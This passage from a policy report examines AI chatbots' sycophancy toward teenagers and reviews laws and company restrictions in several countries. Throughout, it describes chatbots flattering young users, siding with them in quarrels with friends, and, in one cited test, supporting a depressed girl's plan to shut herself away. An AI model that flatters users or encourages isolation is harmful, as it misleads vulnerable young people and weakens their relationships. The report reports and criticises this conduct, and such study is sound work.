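Even a well-tested design helps only the teenagers who keep using it. In a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 54.6 per cent of adults kept the agreeable chatbot when choosing blind. If the 13-year-old's chatbot lectures them about the lunch table, they can open another app within seconds. Saha and colleagues warn that abrupt restrictions may push users to other systems, and the same objection applies to bans on access.

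If a frank chatbot drives a teenager away, the harm depends on where the teenager goes. One who switches to a chatbot that flatters as much as the first did before it was made frank is no worse off in a quarrel with a friend. But switching could be dangerous in other ways, because companion apps did much worse than general-purpose assistants when Brewster and colleagues tested them on teenagers' crises. A company whose chatbot is too stern about friendships may drive a lonely 15-year-old to an app that responds worse to suicidal thoughts.

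The preference for agreement is not overwhelming, however. Nearly half of those adults chose a neutral or a challenging chatbot, and participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment enjoyed an especially flattering chatbot less than the ordinary version. The adolescents in the study by Kim and colleagues chose a warm manner, not bad advice. A chatbot could therefore stay warm but change what it says, by sympathising with the 13-year-old about the secret and then asking about the friend who is eating alone.

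That combination is hard to build. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* found that warmth and agreement tend to rise together, so a developer would have to test for both. A user could also avoid an unwelcome reply by regenerating it, unless the new reply also brought up the friend's side. A company that acted alone could lose users to competitors, but the 13-year-old would gain little by switching if every popular chatbot asked about the friend.

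## Laws, age limits and company restrictions

A law can require every company to make its chatbot more frank, so that no company loses users by acting alone. Most laws on chatbots and children were responses to suicides and sexual conversations, but in September and October 2026, California and New York also restricted flattery by chatbots.

### California and New York

*California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (California Legislature, 2025), the state's first law on AI companions, took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI and suggest a break at least every three hours.

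Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much stricter law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Its main requirements take effect on 1 July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a companion must by default end a child's session after one hour and limit use to two hours a day. It must also keep notifications off and, with some exceptions for those aged 16 and 17, not draw on earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings.

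Companies must also take reasonable measures to prevent many chatbot behaviours, including expressing romantic interest in a child, encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

SB 1119 also deletes the duties that SB 243 created for known minors, and it doesn't delay the deletion. If the deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027, as is usual for California laws signed in 2026, the break reminders will lapse six months before the new time limits begin.

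In May 2025, New York became the first state to regulate AI companions, requiring reminders that the chatbot isn't human and referrals to crisis services, according to Pluribus News. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. That law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, except narrow tools such as customer service bots, so it applies to ChatGPT as well as Replika.

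The law bars companies from offering minors 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature. A chatbot may not flatter a minor, imply that it has a personal relationship with them, or present anything as its own opinion. It may not encourage them to isolate themselves or keep their conversations secret, or use personal information from an earlier session. Companies must check that a user is an adult before offering these features, and each violation can cost up to $25,000.

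According to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, 12 states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July 2026. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that companies have tried to influence the wording of such laws to exempt some of their key products. Exempting general-purpose chatbots would matter a great deal, because those are the ones children mostly use.

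### Bills in Congress and a federal inquiry

Congress had not passed any chatbot bills by early December 2026. The strictest, the GUARD Act, would ban AI companions for everyone under 18. It would also fine companies up to $250,000 if their chatbots engage minors in sexually explicit conduct or push them towards suicide or violence. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by his office.

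The CHATBOT Act relies on parents instead. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* says the bill would require family accounts and parental consent, and Legis1 reports that parents could read their children's conversations. A third bill, the Youth AI Privacy Act, would limit manipulative chatbot design, but the committee weakened it in August, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026).

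The House passed a broader package on children's safety, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117 in June. It requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI and leaves state AI laws in place, according to *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (PYMNTS, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a separate Senate draft would override such laws. If Congress adopted that approach, the state rules on flattery might never be tested. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

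The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into AI companions in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Snap and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they check for harm to children. The FTC can demand internal records that outside researchers never see, including any on how chatbots respond to minors' quarrels, although its announcement focused on safety and data.

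### Australia, China and Europe

Since March 2026, industry codes registered by Australia's eSafety Commissioner have required AI companion services to keep sexual content and material encouraging suicide, self-harm or disordered eating away from under-18s, and to check ages where needed. Australia's separate minimum age of 16, in force since December 2025, applies to social media accounts.

China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. The rules would require a guardian's consent before a minor used a service for emotional companionship. A person would have to take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide, and the service would have to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. The rules would also prohibit companies from designing services to replace social interaction or offering services that damage people's relationships.

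The European Union's AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI. Neither rule sets a minimum age for using companions, but in November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for one of 16, or 13 with parental consent. Italy passed a law in 2025 requiring parental consent for children under 14 to use AI.

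Britain's Online Safety Act was written mainly for services where users share content or search the web. Ofcom, the regulator, has said that the Act covers platforms where users can share the chatbots they make, but some one-to-one chatbots fall outside it. In February 2026 the government promised to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots, but those duties would not cover legal content such as advice about a friend that flatters the user.

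The table compares the main rules and proposals.

| Rule | Self-harm | Sexual content | Disclosure that it is AI | Engagement features | Age of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, in force | Crisis referral | Limits for known minors | Yes | Break reminder every three hours | No minimum |
| California SB 1119, from July 2027 | Crisis referral, plus a parental alert or direct helpline access if danger is imminent | Barred for under-18s | Yes, repeated | Default limits on time, memory and notifications | No minimum, but parents can block under-16s |
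| New York S9051B, from January 2027 | No promoting it to minors | Barred for minors | No posing as human | No simulated relationship or memory of personal matters between sessions | No minimum, but age checks for "unsafe" features |
| GUARD Act, a bill | Fines for soliciting it | Fines | Yes | No separate limits | 18 for companions |
| Australian codes, in force | Kept from under-18s | Kept from under-18s | Not the focus | Not the focus | Age checks for restricted content |
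| China, draft of December 2025 | A person takes over | Barred | Yes | Break reminder after two hours | Guardian's consent for companionship |
| EU AI Act | Only under the general ban on exploiting age | Only under the same ban | Yes | Only under the same ban | No minimum |
| UK Online Safety Act, where it applies | Children protected from harmful content | Children protected from pornography | No | Not the focus | No general minimum for chatbots |

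### What the rules do about flattery and lost contact

Disclosure is the most common requirement, but it is unlikely to change how a quarrel ends, since explicit warnings about flattery did not make adults more willing to make up after one. The two new state laws are more relevant because they address AI companions' replies.

California's rule may miss the most typical cases. The sycophantic reply to the 13-year-old about the lunch table ("It makes sense that you needed some distance") praised nobody, and a court might find nothing excessive in it. New York's ban on "flattery or sycophancy" could cover that reply, but the law defines neither word. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

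Regulators could use Klem and Peters's test of how often a chatbot absolves both sides of the same quarrel, but someone would still have to decide what rate should be illegal.

New York's other prohibitions could make good advice harder to give. A chatbot that told the 13-year-old "I think you were unfair to her" might be stating a personal opinion, which the law forbids. It could still ask what lunch is like for the friend, because the limit on emotional questions applies only to the user's emotions. It could not bring up the quarrel in a new session the next week and ask whether the two had talked. SB 1119 would usually prevent that too, unless a parent turned memory on.

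The rules do less about lost contact with peers. New York's ban on encouraging minors to isolate themselves would cover one of the clearest failures in Clark's test, in which bots supported a depressed girl's plan to shut herself in her room. California's two-hour limit would mainly affect the small group of users who spend whole evenings with a companion.

None of the laws requires a chatbot to encourage a child to go back to a friend. California will make companies assess risks to children before releasing a companion and later pay for independent audits, which could reveal a lot. But the assessments must cover only physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, invasion of privacy and discrimination, which probably don't include a child gradually ceasing to settle quarrels. China's draft comes closest to premise 3 because it treats replacing social interaction as a harm in itself,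 though a company could easily deny that this was its goal.

### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI went further than most laws require. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for under-18s by 25 November, and would limit their chats to two hours a day in the meantime. They could still use the characters to make videos and stories. Families had sued the company over harm to their children, including the suicide of a Florida teenager, and Legis1 reports that Character.AI and Google later agreed to settle. Meta said in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version, but it kept its general assistant available to them.

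The restriction depends on knowing who is under 18. Character.AI estimates age partly from how people use the service and can ask for further proof. The company's figures implied that it had fewer than two million users under 18 worldwide, but Pew's survey suggests that nearly two million teenagers used the app in the United States. The two figures measure use differently, but they suggest that many minors had given an adult's age.

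There is little public evidence about what these teenagers did next. Some may have seen more of their friends, and others may have moved to ChatGPT or a companion app with weaker safeguards. Because the chats stopped on a known date, researchers could run something close to the experiment needed to test premise 3, but only if they were already following the same teenagers and their friendships. A survey taken afterwards would have to rely on the teenagers' memories.

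An earlier change at Replika suggests that some teenagers would have found it painful to lose their conversations on Character.AI. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, Julian De Freitas and his colleagues found that users' posts resembled mourning for a lost partner. Those users were mostly adults, and they lost only part of a relationship, but without warning. Character.AI gave teenagers four weeks' notice before ending their conversations altogether.

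### The case for a minimum age

Common Sense Media recommends that nobody under 18 use AI companions. The GUARD Act's sponsors agree, while the European Parliament prefers a minimum age of 16. Their main arguments are that companions have repeatedly failed safety tests and that parents can't supervise conversations they don't see. A minimum age also removes the need to define sycophancy or predict which teenagers will become dependent.

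An age limit addresses premise 3. If companions reduce a child's willingness to work through quarrels, keeping children away from them prevents that loss, whatever the product is like. This reasoning is strongest for early adolescence, when parents are least able to replace friends, so it supports a limit of 14 or 15 more than one of 18. However, no study has compared the effects of companions at different ages.

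California's September package included a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for under-16s, according to DanvilleSanRamon. Toys like Gremmy had reached children too young to understand a warning or choose their own settings.

### The case against

In 2025, Newsom vetoed a bill that he thought would amount to a ban. In a message reproduced by the California Legislature, he argued that young people can't prepare for a world full of AI "by preventing their use of these tools altogether". Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported SB 1119 partly because it kept access open.

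The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, also opposes blanket bans. Its paper *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues for transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, so that children keep access to useful tools. By that standard, a loss of conflict with peers would not yet justify a restriction, because nobody has documented it in children.

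UNICEF warned in December 2025 that age limits alone would not keep children safe online, and that social media can be a lifeline for those who are isolated or marginalised. This second point applies only partly to AI companions. A gay teenager in a small town can meet others like him on social media, but he won't meet anyone by talking to a companion. He might still value being able to ask it questions he can't ask at home.

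Civil liberties groups are concerned about free expression and privacy. The Center for Democracy and Technology told senators that the CHATBOT Act raises significant constitutional concerns, according to K-12 Dive. The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposes it too, and in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) objects to imposing the same arrangement on every household. A teenager who talks to a chatbot about problems with their father may not want him to read the conversation.

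American courts have not settled how far the Constitution protects conversations between minors and AI companions. The Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornography in 2025, but that category does not include conversations about subjects such as a broken friendship. In the Florida case against Character.AI, a federal judge declined at an early stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

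To keep children out, a company must check adults' ages too. Privacy advocates worry that this makes people hand over more personal information, PYMNTS reports. New York tries to reduce this risk by requiring companies to delete the information immediately and to offer a method that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous. California relies mainly on age information from the user's device or app store. A company that doesn't determine a user's age must give that user the protections meant for children.

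Restrictions may also push children towards worse products. When American states required age checks for pornography, David Lang and his colleagues found that searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51 per cent, while searches for a leading site that didn't comply rose by 48 per cent. Searches for tools that hide a user's location rose by 24 per cent. These figures include adults avoiding the checks, so they don't show how many children did. Still, some teenagers barred from a major companion app would probably look for another.

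A limit on companions alone would also leave advice from general-purpose chatbots unregulated. The GUARD Act might cover more products than the word "companion" suggests. The version reported to the Senate defines a companion partly by whether it simulates an emotional interaction and responds to a user's emotional disclosures (U.S. Congress, *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026*, 2026). ChatGPT could meet that definition when the 13-year-old describes the quarrel, but not when the same child asks about fractions. A company might respond by refusing to discuss friendships with minors. That would remove flattering advice, but also useful advice, such as telling a French boy to go and talk to his friend.

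In its 2025 health advisory on AI and adolescents, the American Psychological Association warns that attachment to AI characters may interfere with real relationships, and asks companies to build in boundaries and encourage human contact. UNICEF, in its updated 2025 guidance on AI and children, asks governments and companies for oversight, safety, privacy and support for children's development. Neither organization relies on a minimum age alone, which seems sensible while the evidence of harm to friendships remains indirect. A stricter default for younger adolescents, which parents could relax, would fit that evidence better than one rule for everyone under 18.

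### Protecting time with other children

Adults can also address the other side of premise 3 by giving children more time with each other and more help when they quarrel. This would be worthwhile even if AI companions turned out harmless, and it needs no age checks.

In a New Zealand trial of unstructured play, Victoria Farmer and her colleagues randomly assigned 16 primary schools either to carry on as usual or to make their playgrounds more adventurous and relax the rules. After a year, children at the schools that changed their playgrounds were more likely to report playing with many others. After two years, they were happier at school. They were also more likely to say that other children had pushed or shoved them, but less likely to have told a teacher.

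That last result could mean that they were settling more disputes themselves, as Piaget would have hoped, or that they were putting up with more. The trial didn't test moral judgment, so it doesn't show which. Parents and teachers did not report more bullying.

Play outside school depends partly on what parents feel free to allow. In 2018 Utah changed its definition of child neglect to exclude letting a sufficiently mature child walk to school or play outside alone, and several states have since passed similar laws. These laws remove one reason to keep children indoors, but children who go out still need to find other children there.

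Schools can also teach children to handle conflict. In 2007 Wendy Garrard and Mark Lipsey combined 36 studies of conflict-resolution programmes in American schools and found that the programmes reduced antisocial behaviour by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Adolescents benefited more than younger children. The effect is modest, but it is on behaviour, which experiments on moral discussion rarely measure. Classroom discussion of dilemmas, as in the Swiss programme, has better evidence for improving children's moral reasoning.

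Restorative practice deals most directly with repairing relationships. When pupils fall out, a trained adult brings them together to say what happened, hear how it affected the others and agree on how to put it right. Chris Bonell and his colleagues tested a programme built around this in 40 English secondary schools. After three years, pupils in the programme schools reported slightly less bullying, by 0.08 standard deviations, but no less aggression. The programme also changed school policies and taught social skills, so the meetings may account for only part of the reduction in bullying.

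In such a meeting, the 13-year-old and the friend would each have to hear the other's account and answer it, an exchange the app could not give them. The meeting can happen only if a teacher notices that one of them is eating alone and both agree to come.
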